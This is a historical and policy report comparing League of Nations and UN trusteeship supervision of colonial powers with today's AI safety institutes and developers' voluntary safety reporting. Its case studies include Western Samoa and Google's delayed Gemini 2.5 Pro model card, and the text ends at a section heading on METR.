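# How oversight without enforcement power changes behaviour, from League of Nations mandates to AI safety institutes

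## The overseers, their powers and a test for constraint

Oversight without enforcement power is supervision by a body that can ask questions, read reports, take complaints, sometimes inspect, and publish what it finds, but cannot fine, dismiss or overrule the party it supervises. One of the longest records of it comes from colonial rule. From 1920 the League of Nations supervised the governments that had taken over Germany's colonies and parts of the Ottoman Empire, and the United Nations continued this work after 1945. Since 2023 several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks. Most of these institutes are in a similar position, because they see only what the companies that build the models agree to show them.

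Scholars have asked since the 1920s what difference, if any, the League's supervision made. The answer depends on what the supervisors were allowed to do and what counts as a difference.

### Mandates under the League

The mandates were a compromise among the winners of the First World War. Australia, New Zealand and South Africa had occupied German colonies close to their own territory and wanted to annex them, while the US president, Woodrow Wilson, wanted an international trust. It was agreed that Allied states would govern the territories, but on the League's behalf and on stated terms. In May 1919 the leaders of the United States, France, Britain and Italy shared out the German colonies, and in April 1920 a conference at San Remo gave Syria to France, and Palestine and Mesopotamia (now Iraq) to Britain. An annotated edition of the League's founding treaty, the U.S. State Department's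 *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, counts ten territorial areas under fifteen original mandates. The populations it lists for 1931, without Iraq, add up to about 17 million people, including five million in Tanganyika and 2,692 on Nauru, a phosphate island of eight square miles.

Article 22 of the Covenant, which set the terms of the mandates, called the well-being of the inhabitants a "sacred trust of civilisation". It sorted the territories into what became known as classes A, B and C, by how ready for self-rule the drafters thought the people were.

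- Class A took in the former Ottoman lands. The Covenant provisionally recognised them as independent nations, which a governing power would advise until they could stand alone.
- Class B covered most of German Africa. Here the governing power ruled directly, but it had to respect freedom of conscience, suppress the slave trade, build no military bases and give other League members equal terms of trade.
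- Class C meant South West Africa (now Namibia) and the Pacific islands. The governing power could run these under its own laws "as integral portions of its territory", with safeguards for the inhabitants. This was as near to annexation as Wilson would go.

Article 22 covers supervision in three short paragraphs. Each governing power had to send an annual report to the League Council, the executive body of member states. The Council had to define how much authority the governing power held if members had not already agreed on it. A permanent commission would examine the reports and advise the Council. Article 22 has no clause on inspections, complaints from inhabitants, or consequences for a governing power that broke the terms. The governing powers also submitted the texts of their own mandates, which the Council reviewed, sometimes revised, and approved. Still, the annual report was a treaty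 obligation, so a government that failed to send one was breaking international law, even if nobody could do much about it.

The Council created that commission, the Permanent Mandates Commission, in December 1920, and it first met in October 1921. Its members sat as individual experts without fixed terms, and most came from states that held no mandate. Some served for most of the commission's existence, including the Swiss professor William Rappard, who stayed for eighteen years, and Lord Lugard, once Britain's governor in Nigeria, who stayed for thirteen. Five of the first nine members were retired colonial governors, ministers or senior officials. The historian Susan Pedersen, whose book *The Guardians* (2015) covers the whole system, calls it an imperialists' club.

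That background limited what the members could see. In the Toynbee Prize Foundation interview *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), Pedersen says that Western Samoa had a representative structure, a working economy and near-universal literacy. Yet when Samoans organised against New Zealand's rule, only one sitting member, the Spaniard Leopoldo Palacios, recognised a national movement much like those in the Baltic or the Balkans. The others saw simple people led astray by agitators, a view Pedersen attributes to race. But the Commission was less compliant than its members' careers would suggest. Pedersen explains this by their long service together, their habit of arguing from the written texts, and the publication of their deliberations. At their first session the members claimed a right to examine every aspect of administration, well beyond the abuses named in the Covenant, and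 decided to ask all the governing powers the same list of questions.

### What the UN Charter changed

*Chapter XII* of the 1945 UN Charter made the inhabitants' "progressive development towards self-government or independence" one of the trusteeship system's basic objectives. The League Covenant had mentioned standing alone only for the class A communities. The new wording was flexible, since development was to proceed "as may be appropriate to the particular circumstances" of each territory, and the Charter set no dates.

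A mandate became a trust territory only when the states directly concerned, including the governing power, had agreed on the terms and the UN had approved them. The governing power therefore helped write the terms of its own supervision and could, in practice, refuse to enter the system, as South Africa did for South West Africa. Eleven territories entered, ten of them former mandates and the other Somaliland, under Italy. The Charter also let the parties label a territory "strategic", which moved its supervision from the General Assembly to the Security Council. The United States, which held a veto in the Security Council, took that option for the Pacific islands it had captured from Japan.

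Governments replaced the experts. Under the United Nations' *Chapter XIII*, the Trusteeship Council had equal numbers of states that administered trust territories and states that did not. Every permanent member of the Security Council had a seat, which brought in the Soviet Union. Decisions needed a majority of those present and voting, so the other half could not outvote the administering states if those states voted together and every member attended. But the Council worked under the General Assembly, where the administering states were a small minority.

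Article 87 of the Charter allowed the Council to consider reports, accept petitions and arrange periodic visits "at times agreed upon with the administering authority", the Charter's term for the governing power. Article 88 required governing powers to report every year on the basis of the Council's own questionnaire. Of these measures, the League Covenant had provided only for the reports. The Council's use of its powers is unusually well documented. The United Nations' legal digest *Article 87* tabulates the petitions by session and territory, and the number of days each visiting mission spent on the ground. Neither of the Charter's two chapters on trusteeship gave the Council any way to punish a governing power.

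### AI safety institutes in late 2026

Britain founded the first of these bodies in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave three reasons for it: developers do their own safety research but to no common standard, some tests need secret knowledge that only a state has, and a government that does not understand the technology will make poor rules for it. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before their release. It began in the science department, but its government web page now places it in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. By October 2025 it had tested over 30 models, in what a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), called "voluntary collaboration"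 with developers.

Companies share models with the institute voluntarily. It cannot compel them to do so, and only legislation could change that (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access stopped for 17 days. It resumed after the US administration dropped the request, according to a newspaper report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British government then announced that evaluations of the latest models were under way "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), wording that reflects the institute's need to ask for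 access.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a later answer under the same heading, describes the institute's role as building up evidence and informing government decisions. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, raised a problem beyond access, objecting that the testing has no connection to regulatory action, so there is no obvious next step after a worrying result. It wants a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and step in when a model does harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

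The American counterpart, part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and NIST's current page for it is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This report uses CAISI, the name under which the center made its current agreements. CAISI is meant to be industry's main point of contact in government. It leads unclassified tests for capabilities that could threaten national security and makes voluntary agreements with developers. NIST says leading companies work with it "on a voluntary basis".

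Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 NIST announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated the older two to fit the new administration's directives. The terms of this oversight can therefore change after an election, even if no developer asks for it.

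CAISI's position had weakened by the autumn. The White House settled a voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026 but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In November the Associated Press reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Another printing of that story adds that a White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The halt in publishing is a serious loss for a body that cannot punish anyone, because most of its influence comes from publicity.

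Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with similar bodies, often set up with British help. The OECD lists Japan, Canada, France, South Korea, Singapore and the United States as members of an International Network of AI Safety Institutes modelled on the British one. Membership does not entitle any of them to demand anything from a developer. The EU AI Office differs because it supervises developers under the EU's AI Act and has legal powers over them. IT Pro's *Reports* noted that further parts of the Act, which require testing and more openness about models, took effect in August 2026. Australia, by contrast, has copied the voluntary British approach.

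| Could it... | Mandates Commission | Trusteeship Council | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| demand reports? | Yes, yearly, by treaty | Yes, yearly, on its own questionnaire | No, it may ask | No, it may ask |
| question in person? | Yes, by practice | Yes, by practice | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |
| receive complaints? | Written petitions, by practice | Petitions, under the Charter | No statutory procedure | No statutory procedure |
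| visit? | No | Yes, at agreed times | Tests models, if the developer agrees | Tests models, if the developer agrees |
| publish? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but had stopped by November 2026 |
| punish? | No | No | No | No |

The British and American institutes have weaker legal rights than even the League had, because governing powers had to report to the League, while developers have no legal obligations to the institutes. But the institutes may well have more direct knowledge of what they oversee. The Mandates Commission never visited a mandate and relied largely on what governments wrote about themselves, whereas institute staff can run a model and see what it does.

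The governing powers were sovereign states with no legislature above them, while developers are companies that the governments running the institutes can bind by law, a difference the table omits. A backstop is a sanction held by someone other than the overseer, such as a court, a legislature or an export-control office. The institutes have far more potential backstops than the League had, and any good behaviour by a developer may be due more to these than to the institutes' testing.

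### A test for constraint

Good conduct by a supervised party is weak evidence that the supervisor constrained it, since the party might have behaved well anyway. Constraint means a change in the party's conduct that would probably not have happened without the oversight, whatever the motive. While reading League and British Colonial Office files side by side, Pedersen found that League attention to child slavery in Hong Kong, an ordinary British colony, had affected British policy. Officials moved to bring in legislation partly for propaganda and partly to keep the League from interfering, which counts as constraint even though the League had not persuaded them.

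Changes differ in how much they cost the party that makes them, and four grades cover the range:

1. Fuller disclosure. A governing power reports a death rate it used to leave out, or a developer publishes a test result it would have kept to itself.
2. Remedy in a single case. An official releases a prisoner whose petition reached Geneva, or a developer fixes a weakness that outside testers found.
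3. Change of policy. The rule itself changes for everyone it covers, as with a labour law or a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities.
4. Surrender of control. A governing power gives up the territory or a share in ruling it, or a developer lets an outsider's finding decide whether a model goes out.

The lowest grade matters more than its rank suggests, because without disclosure nobody outside learns which cases need a remedy.

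Four kinds of evidence can help show whether the oversight caused the change. Timing is the easiest to check. The change should come soon enough after the question, visit or publication for a link to be plausible. Timing alone supports only a suspicion, because supervisors tend to ask about things that are already causing trouble.

Records kept by those being overseen are much better evidence, when researchers can see them. Pedersen warns that the League's archive is misleading when read alone. It holds a lot of public debate but very little private strategy, because the League's secretariat leaked and its officials knew it. British files contain margin notes in which civil servants work out how to handle Geneva, and such a note can show that a minister changed course because of an upcoming session. AI developers' internal messages are mostly closed to researchers, so claims about AI have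 to rely more on the other kinds of evidence and on companies' own accounts of their reasons.

A third approach is to compare supervised cases with unsupervised ones. Ralph Bunche, the American political scientist who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, did this in his Harvard dissertation, which compared French mandates with French colonies. Keeping to one empire removes the differences between French and British rule, but not those between territories. Pedersen rejected a comparative design for her own book because the territories varied in too many ways. Spillover can also hide the effect of supervision. If French officials had improved their practice everywhere because of questions about Togo, mandate and colony would look alike and the comparison would miss the League's effect. The same could happen if an AI developer applied a tester's lesson to models that the tester never saw.

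Pedersen concluded that mandates were not, as a rule, governed better than colonies, or even differently. She thought supervision instead made parts of colonial government a subject of international argument, which affected what the world would accept as legitimate. She reached this conclusion by following issues that became controversies in Geneva. That is a sensible way to find the League at work, but it would tend to miss a governor who quietly dropped a plan to avoid being asked about it.

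The last step is to rule out other causes. In the colonies, these were usually revolt, a change of government at home, and cost. For a developer, they include a competitor's release, a lawsuit, nervous customers and a bill before the legislature. Iraq shows why this step matters. Britain gave up its supervised role there in October 1932, when Iraq joined the League. The introduction to Pedersen's interview suggests that scrutiny in Geneva had become so burdensome that London preferred a client state. If so, that is constraint of the highest grade. But Iraq had also been expensive to hold and had risen in revolt in 1920, and either could have pushed Britain the same way. A 25-year treaty of alliance with Iraq also came into force the day the mandate ended, so it is unclear how much control Britain gave up.

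## Annual reports and questioning of the colonial powers

The Mandates Commission had no right to visit the mandated territories, so it based most of its work on the governing powers' annual reports. It questioned each government about its report and published the exchange.

### The yearly cycle

Each cycle began with the Commission's standard questionnaire. *New Zealand, the League of Nations, and the Mandate over Western Samoa* (Hassall, 2016) reprints the version for C mandates, which has about fifty questions under thirteen headings, from slavery and the arms trade to land tenure and births. The Commission asked about the law, such as whether it recognised slavery, and requested results and statistics. It also asked for the text of every law and administrative decision of the past year, and later drew some of its best questions from these texts.

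The governing power then wrote its report. According to the League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Third Session of the Commission* (1923), the rules at first required twenty copies by the end of June. The Commission's members proposed moving the deadline to before 20 May and raising the number to a hundred, so that every League member could have a copy. They divided the subjects among themselves. For instance, Lugard wrote on liquor and the Swedish member, Anna Bugge-Wicksell, wrote on education.

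After a first discussion of the report, the members questioned the government's representative. This was often a high commissioner, the equivalent of an ambassador, who lived in London and did not run the territory. The Commission preferred to question officials with experience of governing the territory. In the autumn of 1924 it examined eight reports, five of them with officials who governed or had governed the territory, and it asked for more such witnesses. An expert from the International Labour Organization joined in when the subject was labour. The Commission had little time for the smaller territories. That autumn it spent six meetings on Palestine and one on Western Samoa.

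The members then agreed on written observations and sent them to the government for comment and to the League Council. Their wording was very polite. In 1923 the members learned that the population of New Guinea was static or falling, and suspected that labour recruiting was contributing. They wrote that they hoped the next reports would "completely reassure" them. The Commission also published its minutes and told readers they would need them to understand the observations fully.

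In August 1923 the members asked New Zealand to address its Samoan report to the League Council instead of to its own prime minister, and to send all its legislation and a map. The League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Fifth (Extraordinary) Session of the Commission* (1924) records that when they checked a year later, the new report was written for the League, followed the questionnaire and came with twenty sets of the year's ordinances, but the map was still missing.

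### The governments' objections

Governments complained more about publicity than about the questions. In September 1922, when the League Council received the Commission's first findings on the Pacific mandates, Lord Balfour of Britain protested against adopting them without the other side's replies, according to the Auckland Star's *Pacific Mandates* (1922).

Sir Francis Bell, a New Zealand minister, made the fullest case at the League Assembly that month. The Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed most of his speech in *The Mandates* (1922). Bell accepted the duty to report and said New Zealand welcomed advice. But the Covenant made the Commission an adviser to the Council, and he did not accept that the Commission could interpret the Covenant for New Zealand or dictate its procedure. He argued that advice had to be frank to be useful, but that publishing it was then bound to offend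 the government and parliament concerned, so he wanted the Commission to report to the Council in private. He also wanted a right of appeal, so that a government that rejected a criticism would not have to change its laws until the Assembly had ruled on the point.

India's delegate, Sir Sivaswamy Aiyer, replied that he had searched the Commission's report for anything offensive to New Zealand and found mostly praise. He thought the Assembly was entitled to see the material on which the Council had formed its opinion. In New Zealand, *Control of Samoa* (1922), an editorial in The Daily News, sided with Bell and accused the Commission of overestimating its own importance.

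Private reports would have removed the main reason a government had to care what the Commission thought, though Bell had a point about frankness, since the published observations are so mild that readers can easily miss a serious worry in them. The Commission's president, the Marquis Theodoli, answered in July 1923 that it would be regrettable to keep the inquiries from the public, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Mandates Commission* (1923). He offered to have the Commission meet earlier in the year so that the Council could consider the observations before the Assembly saw them. Sir James Allen, New Zealand's high commissioner in London, had also objected to the public meeting that closed each session. Within weeks of Theodoli's speech, the Commission proposed making that meeting optional, saying that nobody had shown a need for it. The Commission went on publishing its observations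 despite these concessions on procedure.

South Africa did not send anyone for the Commission to question in 1922. The Commission thanked Australia, New Zealand and Japan for their cooperation, which Hassall interprets as a message to South Africa. In 1923 South Africa sent its high commissioner and the senior official for South West Africa. The timing is consistent with South Africa being concerned about its reputation, though no South African record among the published exchanges confirms this.

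### Questions and answers on Western Samoa

Hassall used the League archive to trace New Zealand's dealings with the Commission, concentrating on the years up to 1926. Labour came up from the start. Samoa's plantations depended on indentured Chinese workers, whose contracts bound them to an employer for a fixed term, a system that dated from German rule. In August 1922 Allen showed the members copies of contracts signed in Hong Kong and said the authorities could not persuade Samoans to do the work. The following July the labour expert, Grimshaw, challenged this by citing passages in New Zealand's own report that described Samoans working hard when they could see their own interest in it.

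A Dutch member, Daniel van Rees, did much the same with a legal text in 1926. He cited 1925 regulations that required district councils to build main roads without payment or face a fine of up to £2, and asked whether this was forced labour. Sir James Parr, Allen's successor, admitted that some compulsory work existed but said that Samoans' own district councils had imposed part of it.

The members wanted to know what had become of German property, including some butchers' shops, laundries and the Central Hotel. They learned in 1923 that New Zealand had turned German-owned land into Crown land, with no evidence that its value had been credited to the reparations account. By late 1924 New Zealand had assured them that it had paid for the private land and held former German state property only as the governing power. The Commission noted the statement but had no way to check the accounts itself.

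New Zealand had given Samoa £25,000 for public works and lent it another £100,000 at 5 per cent. Members asked whether it was proper to charge Samoans interest when a governing power was not supposed to profit from a mandate, and what would happen if the territory could not repay. Allen promised fuller figures for the next session.

The answers on representation were the bluntest. Samoa's Legislative Council had six officials and six other members, three of them elected, but Samoans could neither sit on it nor vote for it. Asked why, Allen said they would be admitted "when the New Zealand Government thought it wise to do so". In 1925 Bugge-Wicksell read in the report that the Education Board had one Samoan member, and asked whether it could have more. James Gray, a New Zealand official, said the report might mislead someone who did not know the territory, because the member was of mixed descent,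 was registered as a European and represented the Europeans. Only missionaries and officials therefore represented the Samoan population on the board, which the Commission would not have learned from the written report.

New Zealand did not fulfil other requests. In November 1926 Lugard remarked that he had waited more than a year for a promised bound set of Samoa's laws. The Commission had also asked for estimates and accounts, and for information on district councils, village committees, native regulations and the former German estates. None of this appeared in the following annual report. In June 1927 a newspaper quoted New Zealand's prime minister, Gordon Coates, as asking who would answer "such a silly thing", which had "some 500 questions". The 1922 list had about a tenth as many, so he was either exaggerating or thinking of a longer version. The Commission's chairman asked Parr whether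 such remarks helped the cordial collaboration on which the system depended.

### Whether scrutiny made New Zealand more diligent

Hassall concludes that the scrutiny influenced New Zealand, a young country anxious about its reputation, and that its attitude moved gradually from imperialism towards trusteeship. He is largely right about reporting. The report that the Commission examined in August 1923 described a year that had ended sixteen months earlier. By October 1924 the gap was under seven months, and the report had the form the Commission had asked for. This fuller disclosure is the lowest grade of constraint, and it was uneven, as Lugard's missing laws show.

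There is much less evidence that New Zealand changed how it governed. The best evidence is a 1926 education conference in Wellington, which recommended adopting policies that the Commission had put forward. But missions ran most of the schools, and Bugge-Wicksell still had to ask whether the government could speed things up. Hassall worked mainly from League records, so most of his evidence for a new attitude is what New Zealand's representatives told the people who were judging them. He does not quote any internal paper that shows an official in Wellington changing course because of the League.

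The Chinese Free Labour Ordinance of 1923 is the strongest candidate for a policy change prompted by Geneva. According to Hassall, it ended the indenture system and let workers leave an employer and look for another. Sickness and breaches of contract fell sharply in the next year. The timing fits, since the Commission had raised the subject in 1921 and questioned Allen about it in August 1922. In September India's delegate criticised the import of men without women, and Allen told the Assembly that he did not like the word "indentured". In December a British MP pointed out that Allen had repeatedly used the word before the Commission, and asked how the Samoan system differed from the one on Nauru (Hansard (1922)).

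But New Zealand had other reasons to act. Allen told the same Assembly that members of his own parliament were more willing than the League to criticise the treatment of Pacific peoples. A group of parliamentarians had already gone to Samoa to investigate compulsory labour and the absence of the workers' wives. The workers came by arrangement with the Chinese authorities, and many were falling ill, which cost the planters money. It is also unclear how much changed. Workers still signed on for three years, and a British Colonial Office official later wrote that the terms would once have counted as indenture in Britain's disputes with India. But some Chinese workers waiting to go home asked to be moved to the new terms, so they evidently thought them better. The League probably added to the pressure, but nothing in this record shows that the ordinance would have failed without it.

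The Commission did help to spread the reform. In 1924 it congratulated New Zealand on the results and pointed out the Samoan example to the administrators of Nauru, where criminal courts still punished breaches of labour contracts.

In the same observations, the Commission congratulated New Zealand on public health, education and its control of liquor. In November 1926 Parr told the members that the past year had been a great success "from every point of view". Within a year New Zealand faced the Mau, a mass movement against its rule, and Samoan petitions reached Geneva in 1927 and 1928. Some of the earliest protests came from European residents and were about the liquor restrictions. The historian Mary Boyd, whom Hassall quotes, called the administrator George Richardson's first term "a tragedy of good intentions", and thought that better knowledge of Samoan history in Wellington and Geneva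 would have lessened the shock. Her verdict suggests that useful scrutiny had not grown much. New Zealand had become better at answering the questionnaire, but its answers gave the Commission little warning of the unrest.

### Whether governing powers were sovereign

The Commission had more success on the question of whether a governing power was sovereign in its mandate, which came up in nearly every territory. A sovereign power could treat the land, revenue and people as its own. The Commission insisted that the governing powers were not sovereign, and usually made the point through some practical detail.

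In August 1922 the members resolved that inhabitants of B and C mandates should have a national status distinct from that of the governing power's own people. In 1923 Britain asked whether it could enlist volunteers from a mandate in a neighbouring colony's forces. A Nigerian detachment had already recruited 189 men in the British Cameroons. The Commission unanimously found that such recruitment violated the spirit of the mandate, because a governing power could not use the population to add to its own military strength. Another problem that year was a South African law on the railways of South West Africa, which South Africa's representative read as transferring them "in full dominion". In 1924 Japan's report treated the revenue of its Pacific islands as the Japanese government's own. The Commission objected, and Japan's representative said his government was ready to accept the principles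 that the other governing powers followed.

Officials in the territories did not always keep to this line. In June 1927 the administrator of Samoa told a crowd celebrating the king's birthday that they had been part of the British Empire for eight years. New Zealand's own solicitor-general had advised in 1920 that Samoa was not annexed, and Parr begged the Commission not to take the administrator's remark at all seriously.

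The most important challenge came from Leo Amery, Britain's colonial secretary from late 1924. Pedersen, in *No Nazi Empire in Central Africa*, describes him as openly hostile to the League and determined to assert British sovereignty in Tanganyika. In her account, the mandates system worked for years to contain him and like-minded politicians, and Germany also pressed the point after it joined the League. A joint committee of the British Parliament took the League's side in 1931. According to Bentwich's *The development of the "B" and "C" mandates* (1934), the committee held that Britain could not amend the mandate without the League Council's agreement, and that the mandate could end only when the inhabitants were able to stand alone.

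The committee could have reached that reading from the treaties alone, so the Commission deserves only part of the credit. The Commission objected each time a government acted as an owner, so that no such claim could become accepted practice unchallenged. These objections helped the inhabitants less than they might seem to, because the governing power could run a C mandate under its own laws whoever was sovereign.

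### The plan to merge Tanganyika with Kenya and Uganda

Amery also wanted to join Tanganyika to Kenya and Uganda in a single dominion under white rule, a plan known as closer union. In 1928 a British commission under Sir Edward Hilton Young visited East Africa and recommended a federation under a governor-general. Sir Samuel Wilson of the Colonial Office followed to work out the details.

The Mandates Commission discussed the idea repeatedly. It accepted that the mandate allowed a customs and administrative union with neighbouring territories, but held that Tanganyika must keep separate finances so that its revenue benefited its own people. The Commission was slow to take a formal position. In July 1929 its members felt unable to pass a resolution because Wilson's report was not yet out (The Spectator's *The League and Colonial Government* (1929)). British politicians still had to take the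 Commission into account. In July 1930 an MP asked the government at what stage it would put its new policy to the Commission (Hansard (1930)).

The joint parliamentary committee advised against formal union in November 1931, and Bentwich quotes its reasons at length. Nearly all the witnesses thought it was a bad time financially. African witnesses from Tanganyika and Uganda did not want closer ties with Kenya, communications were poor, and most people cared mainly about their own territory. Tanganyika's governor, Sir Donald Cameron, spoke strongly against the plan. The quoted reasons do not include the Mandates Commission's opposition.

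Pedersen gives the Commission a larger role, attributing the defeat to political objections, the Commission's steady opposition, and a German threat to take Britain to the international court. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a committee may leave out a pressure that all its members know about. Pedersen also shows how the pressure could work from inside the British government. William Ormsby-Gore, Amery's deputy and a former member of the Commission, hated closer union and, in her words, "colluded with Geneva" against Amery's plans. The Commission could not block a policy, but its objections were useful to a minister who wanted to block one. It therefore probably contributed to the change of policy, alongside African opposition and lack of money, which might have been enough by themselves.

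The Commission doubted that it had won, and in late 1932 it focused on Britain's statement that the time was "not yet ripe" for union. Rappard warned that the Commission was being invited to slide down a slope "by imperceptible degrees", since a customs union already existed and the territories had just merged their postal services. In January 1933 Britain promised the League Council that it would keep the Commission closely informed, but it did not undo the postal union. The dispute returned after the war. United Nations records of the Trusteeship Council's third session show that Britain assured the Council that new joint arrangements in East Africa would involve neither political union nor a merger of the local governments.

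### Reports written by the overseen

In all these disputes the Commission depended on evidence from the party it was judging. In 1921 the Fono of Faipule, a council of Samoan chiefs that advised the administrator, petitioned King George V for self-government. The Commission had not heard of the petition, so its fifty-item questionnaire could not cover it. Hassall found no mention of the petition in New Zealand's first report, and no question about it from any member of the Commission.

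Some reports were uninformative even when the colonial power was not trying to hide anything. Britain ran its part of Togoland together with the Gold Coast, now Ghana, and in 1923 the Commission complained that Britain's report contained no useful information on public finance. The Commission had to ask the British representative which currency the territory used.

The members could sometimes work around the problem. Van Rees found the unpaid roadwork by reading a regulation, and Grimshaw found a contradiction inside a report. Both relied on material the government had supplied for another purpose. But the members tended to distrust outside evidence when it arrived. In November 1926, as critical press articles about the mandates came in, van Rees called such articles inaccurate and exaggerated and wanted a way to refute them.

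In the preface to the League of Nations' *The Mandates System* (1945), the acting secretary-general, Sean Lester, wrote that governments and League bodies had generally secured the mandates' principles under "the searchlight of public opinion". The League was assessing its own work, however, and public scrutiny had missed a good deal in Samoa.

The Trusteeship Council kept the questionnaire, the annual report and the questioning of a representative, but it added other sources. The United Nations digest describes the procedure in the system's later years. Before each debate, the UN Secretariat prepared its own outline of conditions in the territory. Staff revised the outline after the questioning, and it became the factual part of the Council's report to the General Assembly. A small committee drafted the conclusions and recommendations. From the early 1960s it had two members, one from a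 state that administered trust territories and one from a state that did not. The Council also read each annual report together with petitions on general questions and any new report from a visiting mission. If a government left out something important, the Council might already have heard about it from an inhabitant or from its own inspectors.

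## Safety commitments and reports published by AI developers

AI developers, like the colonial powers, write most of the evidence outsiders use to judge them, but unlike those powers they also choose the questions. Each large developer has a safety framework, a standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. When it releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card (Google calls it a model card) describing that model's tests, risks and safeguards. In risk reports, which are newer and longer, a company sets out its whole argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, given the protections around them.

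Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. Developers' safety reporting began as promises to governments, though California and the EU now require some of it by law. The most careful readers of these reports are mostly private, and they cannot force a developer to answer them. They include academics, journalists, bloggers, campaign groups and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, similarly argues that only reputation and public scrutiny push companies to follow through on the voluntary review of new models that the US government set up in June 2026.

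### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find flaws, with outside help, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They would let outsiders report weaknesses, help people recognise AI-generated content, and publish a report on every significant new model. Finally, they committed to study AI's harms to society and to apply AI to problems such as disease.

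The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025 and to define in it the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments and how outsiders, including governments, took part. But each company set its own thresholds, and neither the White House nor the Seoul text appointed anyone to check compliance.

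Four more companies signed later, and twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by late 2025. xAI produced a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised the final version within three months, but took six months to produce it.

### How researchers scored the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories with a rubric based on the eight White House commitments. They counted only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. Security of model weights was by far the weakest area, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen companies scoring zero.

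The low score mostly reflects a lack of disclosure. A company that scores zero may guard its model weights well without saying so publicly, and there are reasonable grounds for not describing defences to potential thieves. But outsiders cannot distinguish such a company from one with bad security, which is why Wang and colleagues want developers to publish evidence that others can verify.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. In earlier ratings, which their organisation, SaferAI, released in July 2025, Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and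 xAI 18.

Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept, a systematic search for unknown dangers, and a level of capability at which the company would pause development. The criteria were much stricter than anything the companies had signed, so a low score does not necessarily mean a company broke a promise. The missing pause threshold is more awkward for the companies because they had agreed to something similar in Seoul.

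Neither paper can show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. Anthropic had a framework eight months before Seoul, and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 before the White House asked for anything. The best evidence of an effect is probably the cluster of frameworks published around the Paris deadline, several from companies that had previously shown little interest in publishing one. If the commitments did prompt those frameworks, their effect was fuller disclosure, which is the weakest form of constraint.

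### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had signed both sets of commitments. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it advertised the model as ahead of its rivals but published no model card. Within days it opened the model to all users of its free service.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when it became generally available. This was a weak excuse for a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, although the commitments did not rule it out. The White House text covered "significant" public releases without defining them, and neither text set a deadline for the report.

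Google published the first model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief passage on safety tests. On 28 April, more than a month after the release, it added a 17-page document with results for specific dangers. Google had found a significant improvement in hacking ability, though not enough to reach its own danger level. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them or say whether the British AI Security Institute was among them.

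That August, sixty British parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. The signatories asked for a fixed timetable for safety reports and a definition of release that covered any model the public could use. According to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025), Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It also gave the magazine some of the missing names, including Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The British institute had also received the model, but only after its release.

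The protest got Google to make a small disclosure, five months late. The timing makes the cause fairly clear, since Google had not answered the magazine's earlier question about government testing. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card at launch and named the British institute among the bodies that had received early access. That was much of what the parliamentarians wanted, but it is harder to credit to the letter, because EU rules on general-purpose models had taken effect in August and rivals were already publishing on launch day. Google did not adopt the binding timetable, so it could be late again without breaking any rule.

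### METR's reviews of Anthropic

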